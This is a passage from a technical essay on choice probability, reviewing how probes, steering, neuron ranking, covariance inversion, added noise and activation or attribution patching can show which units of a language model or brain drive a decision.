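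Some attempts show early signs of how they will end. Bulut retrained the probe after removing each problem's average activation, and its within-problem AUROC rose to 0.556 after 32 tokens. Probes fitted to individual problems reached 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens for three problems. In two of these, the successful attempts were four to six times as long as the failed ones, so the probes may have detected that the model was about to answer without much reasoning.

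*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a stronger result in a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. Given pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at the same question, a probe on the activations from the first 48 tokens scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of pairs. But a separate language model trained to read only those 48 tokens did about as well. The attempts already contained different words, so the activations may have added little to the text. Steering along directions derived from probes did not improve the model's answers.

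He and colleagues compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same question, matched by relative stage of reasoning, and found a direction that separated them. They then intervened more successfully, changing some outcomes by adding this direction during generation. This is good evidence that the direction can affect the answer, but not that it caused the original difference between attempts, because they recorded it after the texts had diverged.

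Some models reason by passing hidden states forward instead of writing words, which removes this problem with the text. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied two types of these models in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* and found that the output could favour an answer before the hidden states had settled on it. Replacing the whole hidden state with zeros at a single step changed 10–20% or more of the answers to arithmetic problems in several models, but mostly under 10% of the answers to common-sense questions.

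### Single words that change the outcome

Researchers can find where a model settles on an answer by restarting it from different points in its own text. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They generated one answer to a question, then went back to each token, substituted other likely tokens and let the model continue many times from each. Counting the final answers gave an *outcome distribution* for every position, which is the probability of each answer from that point on.

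In some texts, the distribution over answers changed sharply at a single token. For one question about an actor, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until token 34, when almost all the probability moved to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some of these *forking tokens* were words clearly relevant to the answer, but others were punctuation marks or spaces.

Small samples can make the distribution of answers look more erratic than it is. If an answer has a probability of 0.5, its measured share has a standard error of 0.11 with 20 continuations and 0.016 with 1,000. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used up to 1,000 continuations per option at each position, and the curves became smooth except at a few forking points. Most of the volatility in smaller samples was therefore sampling noise, but the sharp changes at the forking points were real. These experiments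 covered multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, extended this method to include activations. For a given question, they collected 500 texts from Llama-3.2 3B that ended in one answer and 500 that ended in another. They averaged each group's activations at every token position and subtracted one average from the other. The design is close to a choice probability analysis because the question stays the same while the outcome varies. But the difference classified new texts best, with about 80% correct, at a position near the end, where the answer had probably already appeared.

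The researchers used the vector from that position to steer the model from different points in one text. In an example about a book's profit, steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", and then almost stopped working. Across positions, steering worked better where the model was more likely to give the target answer without steering (r = 0.57, both quantities on a log scale).

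Zur and colleagues interpret this to mean that models are easiest to steer before they commit to an answer. However, the same result could occur even if the vector's effect on the decision variable stayed constant. Raising a logit difference by 1 increases a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.01 only to 0.027. A vector with a constant effect would therefore appear weaker once one answer became very likely.

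They also trained probes to predict the outcome distribution at each token, using ten questions. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the activations of another model, Gemma-2 2B, as it read the same text. The prediction error was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Most of the information was available from the text, but Llama's activations seemed to contain something more. The researchers tested the probes on held-out tokens, and neighbouring tokens often have nearly the same outcome distribution, so the errors may be higher on new questions.

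### From directions to single units

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, came closer to identifying the units behind a choice. They gave a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters questions, each paired with two documents that supported incompatible answers. Trials varied in the question and the order of the documents. They averaged the activations separately for answers taken from each document, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction.

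On new questions, the direction separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.994, and swapping the documents barely changed this. But it worked best on activations around the words of the answer, and those from the end of the prompt or the start of the response were much less informative. Some of the signal could therefore have come from the answer as the model wrote it.

Steering provided better evidence. In 200 trials, the model took 51.5% of its answers from the second document. Adding the direction to the activations raised this to 74.7%, and subtracting it lowered it to 32.2%. A random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B, where steering changed the source in 28 of 960 trials, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction.

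Assefa and Cho also found about 156 neurons in the Qwen model whose activity during the answer predicted which document the model used. The combined output of these neurons along the steering direction separated the two choices with an AUROC of 0.934. These neurons plausibly contribute to the direction, but the steering experiment changed the direction as a whole, so it doesn't show how much any one neuron mattered.

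*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ranking single units by CP. The researchers sampled several attempts at each problem and paired correct attempts with incorrect ones. They averaged each neuron's activity over the full text of each attempt, then ranked neurons by the difference between correct and incorrect attempts. They kept only neurons whose average was positive for one kind of attempt and negative for the other.

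They then steered the top neurons whenever a separate classifier predicted that the model would fail. In the model Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 60.9% on one set of competition problems and by smaller amounts on most of the other nine tests. Steering randomly chosen neurons made the model worse. The figures 47.8% and 60.9% match 11 and 14 correct answers out of 23, so the largest gains are less impressive than they look. The smaller gains on larger tests make it more likely that the method has some effect.

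The ranking differs from CP in ways that affect whether it finds the right neurons. It uses the raw difference in activity, so it favours neurons with a large range, whereas CP depends only on rank order. It also requires opposite signs, so it would discard a neuron that averaged 3 on correct attempts and 1 on incorrect ones, however well that neuron predicted the outcome. Finally, it averages over the whole text, which includes activity from after the attempts diverged. If failed attempts contain more expressions of doubt, for example, a neuron that responds to such words would rank highly even if it had no effect on the answer.

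*Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) also compares neurons across sampled responses and finds that correct responses activate fewer neurons. This count might help in choosing between responses, but it does not identify which neurons drive the answer.

Even a direction that clearly changes a model's choices gives little information about its individual units. Most of these studies build their steering vectors by subtracting the average activations for one choice from those for the other. In the standard linear model with Gaussian noise, at a fixed prompt, each unit's entry in this vector is proportional to that unit's covariance with the decision variable $d$. The vector is therefore proportional to $\Sigma\mathbf{w}$, so shared noise affects it in the same way it affects CP.

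In the earlier example with three units, A had a weight of 1, B was a bystander that shared noise with A, and C had a weight of 0.3. Their covariances with $d$ were 1, 0.8 and 0.3. Adding a vector with these entries changes $d$ by

$$1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 1.09$$

B has the second-largest entry in the vector but contributes nothing to the effect. An experimenter could discover this by setting B's entry to zero and finding that the vector worked just as well.

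In a linear model, adding $\Sigma\mathbf{w}$ changes $d$ by $\mathbf{w}^\top\Sigma\mathbf{w}$, the variance of $d$. This is positive whenever the units' variability affects the choice, so the vector increases $d$ however many bystanders it includes. Comparing it with a random direction shows that the effect is specific, but not which entries cause it.

A direction can also predict the choice well even when none of its individual units does. In the earlier pool of 1,000 equally weighted units with independent noise, each unit had a CP of about 0.51, but their sum determined every choice and so had a CP of 1. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC whether a few units determine the choice or thousands each contribute very little.

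Failed steering is also hard to interpret. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts in three small models. Across the strengths they tried, 11–23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. Weak steering often did nothing, strong steering often made the text incoherent, and the range that worked differed widely between concepts. An experimenter who tries only one strength could therefore easily miss a direction that matters.

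There is some evidence that better prediction goes with more reliable steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. This comparison was between behaviours, so it doesn't show that the units with the highest CPs have the largest effects on a given choice.

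### How to run a direct test

To measure choice probability in a language model, an experimenter would need trials that share the same text up to the choice but differ in their activations. Repeated sampling alone can't produce these differences, so the experimenter has to create them, for example by adding a little random noise to the units.

The following design would avoid the main problems in these studies:

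1. Choose a prompt and generate an answer. Use resampling to find a forking token where two continuations are about equally likely and lead to different final answers.
2. Keep all the text before that token fixed. On each trial, add fresh, independent noise to the units in one layer at the last shared position.
3. Record those units after adding the noise, along with the difference between the logits of the two continuations. Take the continuation with the higher logit as the choice, which avoids sampling noise.
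4. Calculate each unit's CP for this prompt alone. Repeat the experiment with other prompts, and retest the highest-ranked units on fresh trials.
5. Change the selected units one at a time, and compare their effects with those of units from the same layer that vary by similar amounts but have CPs near 0.5.

Because the noise in the recorded layer is independent across units, bystanders in that layer have a CP of 0.5. Varying irrelevant details of the prompt instead would make the activity more natural, but the units would share much of their variation, and bystanders would again have CPs that differ from 0.5.

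If 4,000 units contribute equally, each has a choice correlation of about 0.016 and a CP of about 0.507. Detecting one of them with 80% power at the 0.05 level would take about 52,000 trials using CP, or 31,000 using the logit difference directly. But each trial takes little compute, because the model can reuse its calculations for the shared text and only has to compute one position.

Units that become active after the fork need a different test, because many of them will only encode which word came next. The experimenter can keep the text of one branch, replace a unit's activity with its value from the other branch, and generate many continuations. If the share of each final answer changes, the unit carries some of the word's effect on the outcome. If the shares stay the same, the unit may only encode the word, or other units may be compensating for the change.

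## Can the units that drive a decision be recovered from the correlations?

A unit's choice correlation depends on both its own weight in the decision and the noise it shares with other units. This dependence follows a known formula, so an experimenter with enough information can sometimes recover the weight. Some methods require a complete record of the shared noise, and others require control over the units.

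### Reversing the formula

The covariances between the units' activities and the decision variable $d$ are the entries of $\Sigma\mathbf{w}$. Multiplying them by the inverse of $\Sigma$ gives back the weights:

$$\mathbf{w} = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(\mathbf{r}, d)$$

This is the same calculation as a linear regression of $d$ on all the activities at once. In the earlier example with three units, the covariances with $d$ were 1 for unit A, 0.8 for the bystander B and 0.3 for unit C. A and B had a noise correlation of 0.8, so the formula gives B a weight of (0.8 − 0.8 × 1)/(1 − 0.8²) = 0. It gives A a weight of 1 and C a weight of 0.3, which are the true values.

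*Relationship between decoding strategy, choice probabilities and neural correlations* recovered the weights of individual neurons this way from synthetic data. It also found that the relationship between CP and weight is highly sensitive to the pattern of noise correlations, so errors in $\Sigma$ distort the recovered weights. If an experimenter estimates the correlation between A and B as 0.7 instead of 0.8, the formula gives B a weight of 0.20 and lowers A's to 0.86. Leaving A out of the recording is worse, because B then gets a weight of 0.8.

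Both problems are severe in brains, where an electrode array records only a small fraction of the relevant neurons. Even for the recorded neurons, $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. For 1,000 neurons, it has 500,500 distinct entries. *Estimating Noise Correlations Across Continuous Conditions With Wishart Processes* (Nejatbakhsh, Garon and Williams, 2023) points out that the number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons, while each trial adds only one measurement per neuron. With fewer trials than neurons, the estimated matrix has no inverse. For example, after 400 trials with 1,000 neurons, at least 600 independent combinations of neurons appear to have zero variance.

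Statisticians often pull the estimate towards a simpler matrix, such as one with no correlations. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues instead assume that similar stimuli produce similar noise, which lets them combine trials from neighbouring stimuli. Either method makes the estimate more stable but can bias it. For instance, if the method underestimates the correlation between A and B, the inversion again gives B some of A's weight.

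In an artificial network, the experimenter can record every unit in a layer for as many trials as needed, but the recording still has to cover every route to the output. In a transformer, some activity bypasses the units of any one layer, and this activity affects the calculation in the same way as an unrecorded neuron.

The inversion also fails if the layer has fewer independent sources of noise than units. Suppose two independent sources of equal variance, $z_1$ and $z_2$, produce all the variation in five units, and $d = z_1 + z_2$. The last three rows of the table show different sets of weights that all produce this $d$.

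| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_1 + z_2$ | $z_1 - z_2$ | $2z_1$ |
| CP | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Possible weights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible weights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible weights | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These three networks would make the same choice on every trial, so we couldn't distinguish them by running more trials. Unit 3 could be the only unit that affects the choice or have no effect on it, and its CP is 1 in both cases. When several sets of weights fit equally well, statistical software often chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which here is 0.14, 0.33, 0.48, −0.19 and 0.29. This solution gives every unit some weight and unit 3 the most, but the data don't support it over the others.

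In the earlier layer of 1,000 units fed by ten sources, the data would determine only ten combinations of the 1,000 weights. A little private noise in each unit would make the inverse exist, but the recovered weights would then depend on very small variations that are easy to mismeasure.

### Checking for the best readout without Σ

Haefner and colleagues showed how to test whether a readout is optimal without knowing the noise correlations. The test compares a unit's threshold with the behavioural threshold. A unit's threshold, $\vartheta_k = \sigma_k / f'_k$, is the stimulus change that shifts its average activity by one standard deviation. The behavioural threshold, $\vartheta$, is the stimulus change that shifts the decision variable by one standard deviation. Experimenters can estimate it from how often the animal is correct.

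Sensitivity is the inverse of the threshold, so the earlier formula for the best linear readout becomes a simple prediction:

$$C_k = \frac{\vartheta}{\vartheta_k}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ has dropped out because its effect on accuracy is already part of the behavioural threshold.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues compared this prediction with the choice correlations measured in the monkeys that judged their heading. A slope of 1 between the two would mean perfect agreement.

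| Area | Slope, physical movement (95% interval) | Slope, visual motion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MSTd | 1.11 (0.83–1.54) | 1.24 (0.94–1.78) |
| VIP | 2.37 (1.97–3.08) | 1.98 (1.41–2.74) |

The correlations in MSTd are compatible with the best possible readout, but those in VIP are not. The best readout of all the neurons would satisfy the prediction in both areas, so the monkeys must have failed to use some of the available information.

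The prediction also failed in V2. In *Decision-Related Activity in Macaque V2 for Fine Disparity Discrimination*, Clery, Cumming and Nienborg recorded 63 neurons while two monkeys judged whether a disc was slightly nearer or farther than its surround. On a comparable scale, the average neuron's threshold was about 2.2 times the monkey's, which would predict a CP of about 0.71, but the measured average was 0.58. In an easier depth task, the more sensitive neurons had higher CPs, but the values again differed from the prediction. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports a larger failure, in which choice signals in V1 and V2 were unrelated to the neurons' sensitivity. The readout may not be linear, however. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* extends the test to nonlinear readouts and finds V1 recordings consistent with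 a nearly optimal one.

Even a perfect match would not identify the units that drive the decision. Suppose unit B is a copy of unit A with extra noise, equal in variance to A's own. The best readout uses only A. B's threshold is $\sqrt{2}$ times A's, so the prediction for B is 0.71, which equals B's correlation with the decision. B therefore matches the prediction even though the readout doesn't use it. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues add that a simple signal fed back from the decision also pulls choice correlations towards the predicted values. Such feedback could make a readout look optimal, but it could not explain slopes of 2 or more in VIP.

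### Adding the effects of silencing

*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* combines choice correlations with the effects of silencing to estimate the weight of a whole brain area instead of each neuron. In its model, each area supplies one estimate of the heading, and the decision uses a weighted average of them, with weight $a_M$ on MSTd and $a_V$ on VIP. Let $\beta_M$ and $\beta_V$ be the slopes from the test above. Silencing one area shows how precise the other is, because the decision then depends on the remaining area alone. If the areas have independent noise,

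$$\frac{a_V}{a_M} = \frac{\beta_V}{\beta_M} \times \frac{\vartheta_{-V}^2}{\vartheta_{-M}^2}$$

where $\vartheta_{-V}$ is the behavioural threshold with VIP silenced and $\vartheta_{-M}$ is the threshold with MSTd silenced.

The earlier toy example shows that this works. VIP's estimate had a variance of 3, MSTd's had a variance of 1, and the decision averaged the two equally. VIP's choice correlation was 0.87, where the best readout would give 0.58, so $\beta_V$ is 1.5. MSTd's was 0.5, where the best readout would give 1, so $\beta_M$ is 0.5. The squared thresholds are 1 with VIP silenced and 3 with MSTd silenced. The formula gives a ratio of VIP's weight to MSTd's of 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches the equal weights used in the decision rather than the best ratio of 1/3.

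If the two areas share noise, the ratio also depends on how much they share. Nobody had measured that amount, so the researchers tried two models of the noise.

In the *extensive information* model, neurons whose responses vary similarly with heading share more noise, as recordings of pairs had shown. This noise partly cancels when a readout combines many neurons well, so the available information keeps growing with the number of neurons. With a good readout, each neuron's choice correlation would then be tiny. The model can fit the large choice correlations in the data only if the brain reads just the noisiest pattern of activity in each area.

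The *limited information* model adds information-limiting noise, which mimics a change in the stimulus. The areas can share some of this noise. The table gives the ratio of MSTd's weight to VIP's, ignoring signs.

| | Extensive information | Limited information |
|---|---|---|
| Best ratio | 2.8 ± 0.5 | 9 ± 4 |
| Ratio inferred from the data | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 14 ± 7 |
| Weight on VIP | Too much | Too little |

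The models explain VIP's high choice correlations differently. With extensive information, the areas' noise has to be nearly independent to fit the behaviour, so VIP can only get its correlations from a large weight. With limited information, VIP shares noise with MSTd and gets most of its correlations that way, much as a bystander would. (The ranges in the last column overlap, so the evidence that VIP has too little weight under this model is weak.)

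Both models also explain why silencing VIP left accuracy unchanged. In the limited information model, VIP has almost no weight in the decision, so silencing it has little effect. In the extensive information model, VIP has too much weight, and silencing it leaves it with too little, which is about as bad for accuracy. In the toy example, the variance of the decision is 1 when VIP has half the weight, 0.75 when it has a quarter, and 1 when it has none. The extensive information model therefore predicts that partly silencing VIP should make monkeys more accurate, and that silencing it completely should roughly double the choice correlations in MSTd. The limited information model predicts little change in either case.

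Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues consider the limited-information model much more likely. Under that model the monkeys use about 80% of the available information, but under the other they would use less than 1% of the information in 1,000 neurons. Recordings from large populations have not settled which model is right. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) reports signs of information-limiting noise. *Downstream Decoders*, a talk summary from World Wide, describes recordings of up to 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. A decoder could distinguish orientations 0.35° apart, almost 100 times finer than the threshold reported for the animals' behaviour. Any information-limiting noise in those recordings would be far too weak to explain the mice's performance.

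In an artificial network, the experimenter can record two groups of units together and calculate how much noise their estimates share, rather than guess which noise model applies.

### Adding independent noise to one layer

Instead of correcting for shared noise, an experimenter can replace it. Take a network that repeats itself exactly on a given input, and on each trial add an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every unit in one layer. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of $d$ with respect to unit $k$. For small noise, each random number $\varepsilon_k$ shifts $d$ by about $g_k\varepsilon_k$. The noise in different units is independent, so unit $k$ covaries with $d$ only through its own effect, and

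$$C_k \approx \frac{g_k}{\sqrt{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_n^2}}$$

A layer of four units illustrates this. The square root in the formula is √0.46 ≈ 0.68.

| Gradient | Choice correlation | CP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The ranking by CP now matches the ranking by effect, and the bystander has a CP of 0.5. The procedure works for the same reason a randomised medical trial does. When a coin toss decides who receives a drug, the treatment can't be related to the patients' age or health, so any consistent difference in outcome must come from the drug. The random number added to a unit is also unrelated to anything else in the layer.

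If the input also varies between trials, the units will still share some of their natural variation, so the experimenter should correlate the choice with the *added noise* alone. If a unit has no effect on the choice, its total activity may still predict the choice because part of that activity comes from a shared source, but the noise added to it won't.

The protection applies only to the layer that receives the noise, because the noise carries through to later layers. A bystander in the next layer that copied the first unit in the table would have the same CP, 0.93. To study that later layer, the experimenter has to run a separate experiment with fresh noise added there.

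Sampling the answer at random weakens the correlations between the units and the choice. Chicharro and colleagues show that a unit's correlation with the binary choice equals its choice correlation multiplied by the correlation between $d$ and the choice. When the network always picks the answer that $d$ favours and the choices are evenly split, the second factor is 0.80. If a language model samples its answer at a temperature of 1 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 1, that factor falls to about 0.31 in this example. The four CPs become roughly 0.66, 0.58, 0.53 and 0.50. Their order is the same, but the experimenter needs many more trials to detect it.

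Stronger noise would compensate for the sampling, but it also changes what the experiment measures. With Gaussian noise of any size, a unit's covariance with $d$, divided by the variance of its added noise, equals the gradient averaged over the noisy trials. This average is close to the gradient at the network's normal activity when the noise is small, but it may not be when the noise is large. For example, suppose $d$ equals a unit's activity when positive and 0 otherwise, and the activity is normally 0.5, where the gradient is 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 pushes the activity below zero on 46% of trials, where the gradient is 0, so the average is only 0.54. Recording the logits instead of the sampled answer avoids the trade-off, because the noise can then be small.

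### Gradients and activation patching

In most artificial networks, CP is a very inefficient way to estimate gradients, because an experimenter can get them without adding any noise. A *backward pass* works back from the output and calculates the gradient of $d$ with respect to every unit at once. In the earlier case of 4,000 units that contribute equally, detecting one unit through added noise took about 31,000 trials, even with the logits. One forward pass and one backward pass give all 4,000 gradients with no sampling error.

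A gradient describes the effect of a small change, but the changes that matter in normal use may be large. *Activation patching* measures the effects of these larger changes. It replaces a unit's activity with its value from another run, usually on a contrasting input, and records how much $d$ changes. Suppose one unit has a gradient of 0.1 and an activity of 0 on one prompt and 20 on another. If the network is linear, patching this unit changes $d$ by 2. Another unit has a gradient of 0.6 but the same activity on both prompts, so patching it does not change $d$. Added noise would give the second unit the higher CP. Patching is therefore better for finding the units that make a network answer two inputs differently, which CP at a fixed stimulus can miss.

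Patching takes one forward pass for each unit on each prompt. *Attribution patching* approximates patching by multiplying each unit's gradient by the difference in its activity between the two runs. According to *RelP* (2025), this approximation needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all units.

| Method, for 4,000 units and one prompt | Approximate cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
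| Added noise, using the logits | 31,000 short runs | Effect of a small change |
| Gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Effect of a small change |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Estimated effect of a replacement |
| Activation patching | About 4,000 forward passes | Effect of a replacement |

Attribution patching can be a poor approximation of activation patching. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the two methods on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

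Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinear calculations later in the network, which bend the response to a large change. They estimate this curvature with one extra backward pass and use it to flag unreliable estimates and correct them. In one case, the correction reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. In another, with unusually large replacements, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and they had to split each replacement into five smaller steps to reduce it to 18%.

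Exact measurements of a few components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt the estimates for many components have errors of the same sign. They measured a small sample exactly and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. This correction left up to 26% less error than using the same computing time to exactly measure the components with the largest estimates.

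Attribution patching is more reliable in some networks than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with activation patching in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the effects estimated by attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with those measured by activation patching. In the other model, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect for one type of change to the input, but activation patching found a negative one.

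A CP measured with small added noise also reflects the gradient, so it has the same weakness as attribution patching and would have missed the underestimated head in GPT-2. A sensible procedure is to use gradients to make a shortlist and then patch each unit on it. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate results from changing components one at a time don't show what happens when several change together, so the experimenter should also patch the shortlisted units as a group.

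### When CP still adds something

CP is most useful when gradients are unavailable, as in brains and some artificial systems. For example, when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it samples words between a unit's activity and the final choice, and an ordinary gradient can't pass through a sampled word. An experimenter can still add noise to the units before the reasoning starts and correlate that noise with the final answer. These correlations reflect every route from a unit to the answer, including those through the text, although the sampling will make them weak.

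The other case is a network whose own noise is part of how it works, such as one whose units still vary randomly after training. A gradient gives the effect of a given change in a unit but not how much the unit varies. If the units' noise is independent, CP reflects both, so it ranks units by how much variation they add to the decision variable. If the units share noise, the experimenter needs both the gradients and $\Sigma$ to find the source of the variation in the choices.
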